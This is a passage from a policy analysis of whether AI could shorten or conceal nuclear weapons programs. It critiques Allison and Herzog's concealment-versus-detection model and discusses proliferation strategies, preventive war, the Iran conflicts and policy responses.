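Under the warning-time condition, losing a few weeks matters when a government has barely enough time to stop a breakout. If the government needs three months to respond, cutting the breakout from 12 months to 11 makes no difference, but cutting it from 13 weeks to 11 could decide the outcome. Suppose a government doesn't know its margin, which is equally likely to be anywhere from six months short to six months to spare. Losing one month would then turn success into failure in one case out of 12, a modest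 but unwelcome increase in the chance of another nuclear-armed state.

Crisis Group's argument is therefore convincing for breakout times of six months or more but much weaker for breakout times of weeks. AI that saved a month would matter little for a well-inspected program that is years from a weapon, but it could matter a great deal for a hidden program that is close to one.

AI may also help governments that are monitoring for a breakout. It could search satellite images, trade records and intercepted messages faster than analysts can, and so reduce the months that Hayden and colleagues allowed for confirming a violation. It would do less to speed up the rest of the response, since Russia and China might still refuse to support sanctions, and inspectors would still need Iran's permission to enter the tunnels.

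## A model of AI, concealment and detection

If AI helps both the states that hide nuclear programs and the governments that look for them, the outcome depends on which side improves faster. Allison and Herzog modeled that race mathematically in a September 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis*. The Society for Risk Analysis gave it a best-paper award, according to *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (Herzog 2025).

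The model estimates how many secret attempts to build a weapon would go undetected worldwide in the ten years from 2025, not how long a state would need to build one. Allison and Herzog describe its central index as a heuristic for comparing policies and say it is not meant to predict anything.

### How the model works

The first part is an index of how well states can hide a weapons program:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−g × t))

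Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g sets the speed of growth. P follows a logistic curve that starts at 20, rises faster and faster at first, and then levels off at 120. The ceiling represents limits that AI can't remove, such as the supply of material.

A second index, D(t), measures how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can detect such a program. It starts at 50 and rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose steps because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's hidden program in 1991. Commercial demand, by contrast, improves AI continuously.

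The gap between the indices, P − D, starts at −30 and determines the chance of detection:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

| Gap (P − D) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −30 (2025) | 99.999% |
| −10 | 98% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +10 | 12% |

The chance never falls below 10%, because some programs would come to light however well a state hid them.

The last input is the rate of secret attempts, 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog get this by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a program in any year. The expected number of undetected attempts is this 0.05 rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years.

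Allison and Herzog run the model with three speeds of AI growth. In "Limited AI", the technologies that help a state hide a program double in capability about every three years. In "Disruptive AI" they double every 25 months, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot" in detection, with much larger upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In a further variation, more states try when the hiding side has a large lead, which can raise the rate of attempts to up to four times its normal level.

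| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upgrades to detection | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Large early investment in detection | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Large early investment, more states tempted | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33% chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76% chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they think governments would gain more from controlling the technology, or from reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

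### The year the curves cross

The first two rows of results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. Detection is nearly certain while the detectors are more than ten points ahead and close to its 10% minimum once they are ten points behind. The gap usually passes through that range within a few years, so the model behaves much like a switch. Before the curves cross, almost no attempt escapes detection. Afterward, about 90% do. If t* is the year in which they cross, then:

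Expected undetected attempts ≈ 0.05 × 0.90 × (10 − t*) = 0.045 × (10 − t*)

| | Year the curves cross | 0.045 × (10 − t*) | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.253 | 0.261 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.402 | 0.403 |
| Disruptive AI, early investment | 7.2 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Transformative AI, early investment | 1.4 | 0.387 | 0.388 |

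With the starting values fixed, t* depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. The simulation therefore adds little to its assumptions, and its prediction that concealment will overtake detection in 2026 is only as credible as the assumed rate of 0.40.

The shortcut also explains why early investment delays the crossing by only about four months in the fastest case. The upgrades in years 3 and 6 come too late to restore the lead.

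In the slowest case, early investment mostly postpones the risk. P is still climbing toward 120 after D has stopped at 82, and the curves cross after 10.3 years, about four months after the simulation ends. Allison and Herzog write as if they never cross. Over 15 years, with no further upgrades, the expected number would be about 0.21, compared with 0.39 without the investment. The investment delays the risk by about four years, which could be well worth having, but a ten-year window makes it look like a permanent solution.

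The hiding side eventually wins in every scenario because of the ceiling chosen for it. That ceiling is 120, while detectors reach 59 with ordinary upgrades and 82 with the largest ones.

### The detection formula

Allison and Herzog print the detection formula twice, with opposite signs in the exponent. In equation 2 the exponent is negative, so a state becomes easier to catch as it gets better at hiding. At the starting gap, equation 2 gives a 0.0006% chance of detection. Equation 5, the version given above, has the right sign. The published results must come from equation 5, because equation 2 would reverse their order, giving about 0.31 undetected attempts with the slowest AI growth and 0.05 with the fastest. The mistake also appears in a formula in the appendix but doesn't affect the results.

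The starting chance of detection is a more substantial problem. Allison and Herzog say they chose the 0.4 in the formula to match an IAEA target of about 90%. But at the detectors' starting lead, the formula gives 99.999%, which leaves a secret program about one chance in 180,000 of escaping detection. It gives 90% only when that lead has shrunk to about five points.

According to the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, the 90% figure is the higher of two preset detection probabilities (the lower is 20%) used to decide how much declared nuclear material inspectors need to sample. The 2022 edition notes that the probability inspectors achieve can be lower. Neither edition presents 90% as the chance of finding a plant that a state never declared. The surprises in Iraq and Syria suggest that even 90% may be optimistic for such plants.

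Replacing 0.4 with about 0.07 would make the formula start at 90%. The results with ordinary upgrades would hardly change (about 0.18 for the slowest growth and 0.40 for the fastest), because more attempts would go undetected before the crossing and fewer after it. But early investment would help less. In the slowest case, it would cut the expected number of undetected attempts by roughly three-quarters instead of 98%, assuming it still made the formula 1.5 times as steep.

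### The variation in which more states are tempted

The highest result, 1.44, depends on how leaders would respond to a better chance of escaping detection. Allison and Herzog suppose that two or three states that would otherwise hold back might start secret programs, and they acknowledge that these parameters are based on plausibility rather than precedent. The idea is reasonable, but it more than triples the result for the fastest case, and no data support the size of the increase.

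The published figures also don't quite match the printed parameters. With the printed value of 0.10 for how sharply states respond, the formulas give about 1.34 for the fastest growth and 0.42 for the middle case, but the paper reports 1.44 and 0.36. A value of about 0.2 comes close to both reported figures, so the simulations probably did not use the printed value. The order of the scenarios is the same either way.

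### Where the inputs come from

The growth rates come from general technology trends, none of which measures concealment. For the slowest rate, Allison and Herzog cite the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery, even though the imagery mainly helps the detectors. The middle rate matches Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years) and the time between two generations of OpenAI's models. For the fastest rate, they cite "Ray's Law", under which some AI capabilities double every seven months, but they give no source for it.

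The seven-month doubling time matches an older estimate of how quickly AI models have progressed to longer tasks, mostly in software. METR (2026) still finds that rate for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Using the shorter time in the model raises the result only from 0.40 to 0.42. Unless more states are tempted to try, faster AI progress cannot raise it above 0.45, because in the model only half an attempt is expected in ten years and detectors always catch at least a tenth of attempts.

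A bigger uncertainty is whether progress on software tasks makes a weapons program any easier to hide. Doubling the amount of programming a model can do doesn't halve the visibility of an enrichment plant. States may also be slow to absorb AI, as Alexander Montgomery argues. If P stayed at 20 for three years and then grew at the fastest rate, the expected number would be about 0.26, the same as in the middle case.

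The starting values matter as much as the growth rates. Allison and Herzog say their simulations are robust to changes in the starting gap as long as detectors begin ahead. This is true of the order of the scenarios but not of the numerical results. If P started at 40 instead of 20, the slowest AI growth would give about 0.38, nearly as much as the fastest growth gives when P starts at 20. Nobody has measured either index, so there is no evidence that 20 is a better starting value than 40.

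The attempt rate is easier to check against history. Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They exclude Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began before 1991, which leaves two in 34 years, or 0.06 a year. But Jacques Hymans also dates the start of Iran's program to before 1991, and excluding it would leave only Syria, or 0.03 a year. Adding Libya, which they omit, to the original four would give 0.15. The expected number of undetected attempts is proportional to this rate, so in the fastest case it could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2, even if no additional states are tempted to try. The count also leaves out undiscovered programs, which are the kind the model is about.

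In these scenarios, AI also helps detectors much less than it helps states hiding programs. Allison and Herzog include AI-assisted monitoring in the early-investment package, but the upgrades to detection are the same size whether AI grows slowly or very fast. They defend this by citing bureaucratic delay and tight budgets at verification agencies. That is a fair description of the IAEA, but less obviously of rich countries' intelligence services, which can buy the same commercial models as everyone else.

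### Other caveats

Allison and Herzog acknowledge much of this. They write that they use scenarios instead of a single forecast because analysts lack the data to assign confident probabilities to the main variables. To isolate the effect of technology, their model also leaves out the politics behind a decision to seek a bomb and treats each attempt as independent of the others.

Their summary of what matters most is less reliable. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI grows fastest. In their formula, that change would lower the share of attempts that escape detection after the crossing from 90% to 85%, a cut of about 6%. Their appendix supports the smaller effect, since it reports that lowering the minimum from 25% to 5% raises the risk by about a quarter.

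The model also ignores how long a program takes. It gives each attempt a single chance of detection, based on the gap at that moment. A real program takes years, during which detectors get many chances and may improve. The model ignores warning time as well, so detecting a program a week before its first device is ready still counts as a success.

### What the model can teach

The model's most useful lesson, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that an upgrade to detection does most good if it arrives while detectors are still ahead or nearly level. Allison and Herzog say that when concealment is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. In the fastest case this is true of the first ordinary upgrade, though the reduction is tiny. In the middle case, that upgrade already arrives before the curves cross, so bringing it forward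 achieves almost nothing, while doubling its size delays the crossing by about six months. A government would need to know roughly how much of its lead is left before it could choose between an earlier upgrade and a larger one.

The model also supports the argument for reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. Halving the rate of attempts halves the expected number in every scenario, including the fastest, where the whole early-investment package reduces that number by only about 3%. The model does not account for what either policy would cost or whether it would work.

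Allison and Herzog have put an interactive version of the model online, so skeptics can try their own assumptions. Choosing better ones would take data that hardly exist in public:

- **Concealment:** governments could run exercises in which one team plans a fictional program, with or without AI, and another team looks for signs of it. The difference in how often, and how soon, the second team succeeds would be a direct measure of what AI adds.
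- **Detection:** agencies could test their analysts on archives that contain known past sites, and record how many they find and how long they take.
- **The link between the two:** historians could compare when past secret programs began with when outsiders first noticed them. This would give a distribution of detection times, which is more useful for estimating warning than a single probability.
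- **Attempts:** declassified records could improve the count of states that started secret work, and might show whether their leaders had been waiting for a better chance of escaping notice.

Intelligence agencies may already have some of this information. They have good reason to keep it secret, because a state could also use a published detection rate to estimate its chances of going undetected.

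## What faster programs would mean for deterring proliferation

Allison and Herzog's model mostly takes the number of secret attempts as given. In reality leaders choose whether to make one, and other governments try to influence that choice. A leader who coldly compared the gains with the risks would go ahead only if:

Chance of finishing × value of the weapon > chance of being stopped × penalty + cost of the program

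Good inspections and intelligence make a state less likely to finish a nuclear weapon, and threats of sanctions or force raise the penalty for trying. A security guarantee from a stronger country makes the weapon less valuable, because it already provides some of the safety the weapon would bring. A long program costs more and gives others more time to find it.

A faster program would weaken detection most directly, since there would be fewer months to notice it. It would also weaken the threat of force, because a strike has to come before the weapon is finished. Sanctions can continue for decades afterward, as they have against North Korea, so a leader who fears isolation more than bombing would gain less from speed.

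The effect on security guarantees is harder to predict. Levite and Dalton write that in the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea if the country persisted with a weapons effort. Such a threat works while the ally still needs protection, and a faster program would shorten that period. But an ally that could build a weapon quickly if the guarantee failed has less reason to start early.

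Shaw (2022), reviewing Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, identifies two main policy levers in the book. One is to delay a nuclear program, which buys time for a new government or a change of mind. The other is to deepen disagreement inside the country about whether to build a weapon. AI could make delay less effective, but it has no obvious effect on internal disagreement.

### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

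Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studies how states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas most of his colleagues had studied why. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) distinguished hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. In *Seeking the Bomb*, he divides hedging into three kinds and predicts each state's choice of strategy from a short series of questions about its threats, protectors and domestic politics.

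| Strategy | Who uses it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | States with no acute threat | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | Threatened states with a major power's formal protection | Japan, West Germany |
| Hard hedging | Threatened states with no such protection and no agreement at home | Sweden, Switzerland |
| Sprinting | Determined states that nobody can stop | United States, Soviet Union |
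| Sheltered pursuit | Determined but vulnerable states that a major power finds useful | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | Determined, vulnerable states without a shelter | Iraq, Libya, South Africa |

Of the ten states that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to another review of the book (Switzer 2024). That count depends on a judgment call about North Korea. The book classes its program as sheltered by China, while a 2017 profile, IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats*, treats it as a secret program that worked. Counting North Korea as a secret program would make the record two successes out of eleven.

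Narang says in the profile that having to hide makes a program inefficient, which gives others time to detect it. AI might reduce both the inefficiency and the time. Suppose a hider has a 10% chance of success and the risk of being stopped is spread evenly over the program's life. Shortening the program by 20% raises the chance to about 16%, and halving its length raises it to about 32%. Leaving aside the cost of the program, a leader with a 10% chance should try only if the weapon is worth more than nine times the penalty. At 16% the weapon has to be worth about five times the penalty, and at 32% about twice.

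So a modest speed-up would leave hiding a nuclear program a bad bet, and only a very large one would make it attractive to a cautious leader. Even this may overstate how much AI would help, because several states that tried to hide their programs failed through bad management, which faster calculations wouldn't have fixed.

Only major powers can sprint for a bomb, and all of them already have nuclear weapons. A smaller state could sprint only if it could finish before anyone attacked. Even Iran, which in 2025 was about a week from having enough material for a bomb, was still months from a device. AI would have to cut those months to weeks, and the partial speed-ups that seem plausible today fall well short of that.

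Faster programs would probably benefit hedging more than any other strategy. A hedger runs little risk of punishment, and its option to build a weapon becomes more valuable if the final steps take less time. It could also stop further from the threshold, with less uranium and fewer suspicious facilities, and still be the same amount of time from a weapon. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* quotes Narang, who calls hedging "very prominent" and names Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran. If AI reduces the disadvantages of waiting, some states that would have started a secret program might be content to hedge. That would be a limited benefit, because their neighbors would have more trouble telling a hedger from a country with a large civilian nuclear industry.

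Two objections limit how far we can rely on this scheme. Switzer argues that a state's trust in its protector is what matters, regardless of any treaty it has signed, and regards the theory as a heuristic that nobody can test statistically. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons. We therefore can't use Narang's work to determine whether AI would tempt countries that have never considered them.

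### Why a shorter window tempts others to strike first

A country that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, which political scientists call preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that whether this happens depends on how visible the rival's weapons work is. If everyone can see a state start building weapons, the threat of attack deters it from starting and there is peace. If the work is hard to see, the state may be tempted to finish in secret and present its rivals with a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building weapons.

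Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the passage of time by modeling one state that works on a weapon while another sees its progress only imperfectly. If there is no deal, and a nuclear-armed rival would be worse for the watching state than a war, that state waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because it may misjudge its rival's progress, it can be taken by surprise or start a war by mistake.

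A much simpler rule than either model shows why speed matters. The watching government attacks now if:

Chance that the rival finishes before the next opportunity to act × harm from a nuclear-armed rival > harm from a war

Suppose a government decides each month whether to attack a rival's nuclear program, and thinks a war would be a fifth as harmful as a nuclear-armed rival. It attacks when the chance of the rival finishing in the coming month exceeds 20%. If the rival is equally likely to finish in any of the next 12 months, that chance is about 8%, so the government waits. Shortening the period to four months raises the chance to 25%, and the government attacks.

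The chance in that rule is the watching government's own estimate. Suppose it hears that the rival is using AI and thinks the remaining time is equally likely to be three months or 12. The average chance for the coming month is then about 21%, just high enough for it to attack under the rule. Yet the rival might have no useful AI. Exaggerated claims about AI could therefore cause a war even if the technology saved almost no time, and a threshold state that boasted about its AI would be taking a serious risk.

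AI could also move more of the preparation onto computers, where outsiders are less likely to see it. Debs and Monteiro worry about preparation that is hard to see.

The historical data fit the idea that governments wait until a nuclear program nears success before attacking it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes Bas and Coe's test of this idea on 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks were rare even when success was estimated to be less than four years away, occurring in about 6% of those cases, compared with 1.9% when it was estimated to be further away. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the nearer cases. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that wants to attack has a reason to produce a short estimate.

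Attackers have not limited themselves to weapons programs. An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten strikes on nuclear programs and notes that many of the targeted programs were "peaceful" and under IAEA inspection.

Bas and Coe also find that delaying a program or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation, because an observer who sees little progress may relax and give the state an opening. By the same logic, a state known to have a fast program would keep observers alert and might decide not to try. That helps only when observers know how fast the program can go. If AI speeds it up without their knowledge, they relax when they should be watching closely.

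Faster programs may also make negotiation harder. In a separate paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that governments are most likely to reach one when a program is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep building. If AI shortened the wait for the better offer, the state would lose less by refusing the early one.

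### What the wars with Iran say about the theory

Israel justified attacking Iran in June 2025 partly by arguing that Iran could soon build a nuclear weapon. In *Operation Rising Lion*, his speech on the first day of the attack, Netanyahu (2025) said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. He said Iran could produce a weapon in a year or possibly "within a few months", according to the Israeli news agency TPS. The *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron* to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva called the danger, including Iran's missile program, "existential and imminent".

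Netanyahu's timeline was for building a weapon, not for breakout. Iran's breakout time had barely changed since 2022. Levite and Dalton write that in 2012 Netanyahu publicly drew a red line at 20% enrichment. Iran went far past that level, but Israel held off for years. It acted after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold toward a weapon.

This is close to what Bas and Coe would expect, with the attacker waiting a long time and striking when the weapon seems near. The disagreement between American and Israeli intelligence also fits Debs and Monteiro, whose attackers act on inconclusive evidence. But a single case that fits well provides only modest support. An attacker's expected losses matter as much as the rival's timeline, and a government that came to expect smaller losses from war would also choose to strike.

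The war of 2026 fits less well. American intelligence judged Iran to be further from a bomb than before the first strikes, yet a larger war followed. *Trump moves closer to a major war with Iran* (Ravid, 2026) describes little public debate about the coming military action ten days before the war began. In June, President Trump justified the war by citing an Iranian promise never to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign minister had made the same promise before the fighting started, according to *Trump Justifies War by Citing Nuclear Promise Iran Already Made* (Walker, 2026). These arguments concerned whether Iran should ever have a bomb and did not refer to a particular date.

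One plausible defense of the theory is that the loss of inspections made the true timeline unknowable, so the published estimate reassured nobody. Bas and Coe's test also leaves out countries already at war, because a state has less to lose by attacking a country it is already fighting. After June 2025, the United States and Israel had already faced some of the political consequences of attacking. A short window seems to have contributed to the first decision to attack but may not have been necessary for the second.

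Ray Takeyh argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that recurring strikes have replaced the effort to contain Iran through agreements, and that they delay the program without ending it. If so, the timing of strikes depends on how fast Iran rebuilds, and AI that helped Iran rebuild faster would bring the next round forward.

### Two lessons for other states

Many people concluded from these wars that only a finished weapon protects a country. Trump endorsed the idea in September 2026, when he told a Republican convention that if Iran had a nuclear weapon, he would be phoning its supreme leader to ask politely what he could do for him, "as opposed to bombing the crap out of him" (DeCamp 2026, *Trump Says If Iran Had a Nuclear Weapon*). Levite and Dalton think leaders in Tehran could reasonably compare their own fate, and that of Ukraine, Libya and Iraq, with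 North Korea's.

Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister, he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*. In *Nuclear deterrence* (2026), published in November by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, the secretary of Iran's security council says that no new decision has been made and that the debate is "whether we want to keep the same doctrine we had before the war". The Israeli scholar Zisser argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran needs to develop a nuclear weapon to have chance at survival* that Iran now considers a bomb essential to the regime's survival. Iranian officials have a reason to encourage that belief, since threatening to build a bomb is one of the few deterrents they have left.

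The other lesson is that threshold status invites attack. Iran's program brought it sanctions, two wars and the deaths of many of its scientists, but no weapon. Levite and Dalton expect this to make some governments reconsider the risks. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* takes the middle position that the ability to build weapons can bring security and influence but can also cause instability.

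Both lessons can be right. A finished weapon may protect a state very well, but the state has to survive long enough to build one. North Korea did so under China's protection, which Iran lacked. In the leader's calculation at the start of this section, the wars raised both the value of the weapon and the penalty for trying to get it. Which change matters more depends on the chance of finishing, which AI could alter. A leader who thinks AI has made the work short and easy to hide will take North Korea's example more seriously than Iran's.

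### Governments now weighing the option

A task force of former American officials and scholars concluded in 2025 that, apart from Iran, the states most likely to seek a bomb soon are US allies or security partners (Belfer Center, *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*). The evidence varies a great deal by country. The statements in this table come from Levite and Dalton's July 2026 paper, except for the entry on Turkey.

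| Country | Evidence | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Many politicians and some former officials urge "nuclear latency", meaning the ability to build weapons | American alliance, and no US consent to enrichment and reprocessing like Japan's |
| Poland | President Karol Nawrocki has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential" | NATO membership |
| Japan | In 2025 the prime minister announced a review of the country's non-nuclear principles | Opposition at home, American alliance |
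| Saudi Arabia | Leaders say they will match Iran if it acquires nuclear weapons | Iran has not done so |
| Turkey | Switzer reports Narang's hint in 2024 that it is close to having the leverage for sheltered pursuit | NATO membership |

None of this is evidence of a weapons program. Nawrocki's phrase could cover hosting allied weapons as well as making Polish ones, and the case for Turkey is one scholar's reading of its position. Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law in June 2026, but that only changes what is legal there.

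South Korea has the most open movement for a threshold capability. Japan has the most relevant technology, and its leaders have long used it in bargaining. Satoshi Morimoto, while defense minister, called the country's civilian nuclear program a "latent deterrent". According to Shaw's review, whenever the region becomes more dangerous, Japanese leaders hint at building nuclear weapons and the United States reaffirms its protection.

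AI may save these countries more time than it would save Iran, since they have good engineers but little experience of weapons work. They also worry less than Iran about an American attack. However, North Korea, China or Russia might attack them preventively, and they could lose their alliance with the United States.

### How governments could respond

Levite and Dalton propose requiring more openness from any state that nears the threshold. States that enrich uranium above 20% or separate plutonium would have to accept special monitoring, show a commercial need and keep their stocks below agreed limits. A standing body under the Security Council could investigate warhead work, which the IAEA normally can't. These duties would be useful if AI shortens programs because they apply before any violation and so don't depend on a quick reaction. They would also provide the kind of visibility that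 Debs and Monteiro argue keeps the peace.

Levite and Dalton raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that countries without nuclear weapons will not accept new burdens while the nuclear powers make no progress on disarmament. Incentives such as easier access to reactor technology might reduce this resistance, but the states of most concern could still stay out. This kind of monitoring would also cover the uranium much better than it would cover the software.

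Governments could instead agree in advance on how to respond, so that they lose less time arguing. Expelling inspectors might trigger sanctions automatically, for instance. But evidence often arrives in pieces, and an automatic response to a false alarm could start one of the mistaken wars that Bas and Coe describe. Shorter timelines increase that risk by adding to the pressure to act before anyone has checked the evidence. It seems sensible to automate sanctions, which governments can lift, and to leave decisions about force to human judgment. Automatic sanctions would still need the agreement of Russia and China, or a coalition large enough to hurt the target without them. Announcing a response in advance also doesn't commit anyone to it, as Netanyahu's unenforced red line showed.

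Controls on AI models and computing power, which Allison and Herzog favor if AI improves very fast, are meant to keep AI from speeding up weapons programs. They might make it hard for a state under sanctions to train a large custom system for its weapons engineers. But good open-weight models are already in circulation, and nobody can recall them. A more awkward problem is that most of the countries in the table above are American allies, to whom Washington wants to sell advanced technology, and South Korea makes some of the memory chips that AI systems run on. Controls strict enough to slow an ally's possible weapons program would damage its civilian economy and its trust in the United States, and the loss of trust would make it want a bomb more.

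One of the task force's five proposals is to strengthen alliances through firmer assurances and closer integration of allies' conventional forces and missile defenses. This approach has worked before. Italy drew American attention to a nuclear weapons project it was discussing with France and Germany, and ended up with a share in NATO's nuclear arrangements instead. Faster engineering also weakens this approach less than any other response, because a government that doesn't want a weapon has no reason to use faster methods of building one.

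Its weakness is that a promise reassures allies only as far as they believe it. The task force's chairs warn that doubts about American commitments can lead allies to reconsider their rejection of nuclear weapons. Rewarding restraint also encourages other states to approach the threshold and wait for an offer. Washington can't offer Iran an alliance, so reducing demand there would take something more like the 2015 agreement. Narang regarded that agreement as a model because it delayed the program and strengthened the Iranians who opposed a bomb. He wrote that the biggest threat to it turned out to be domestic politics in the United States.
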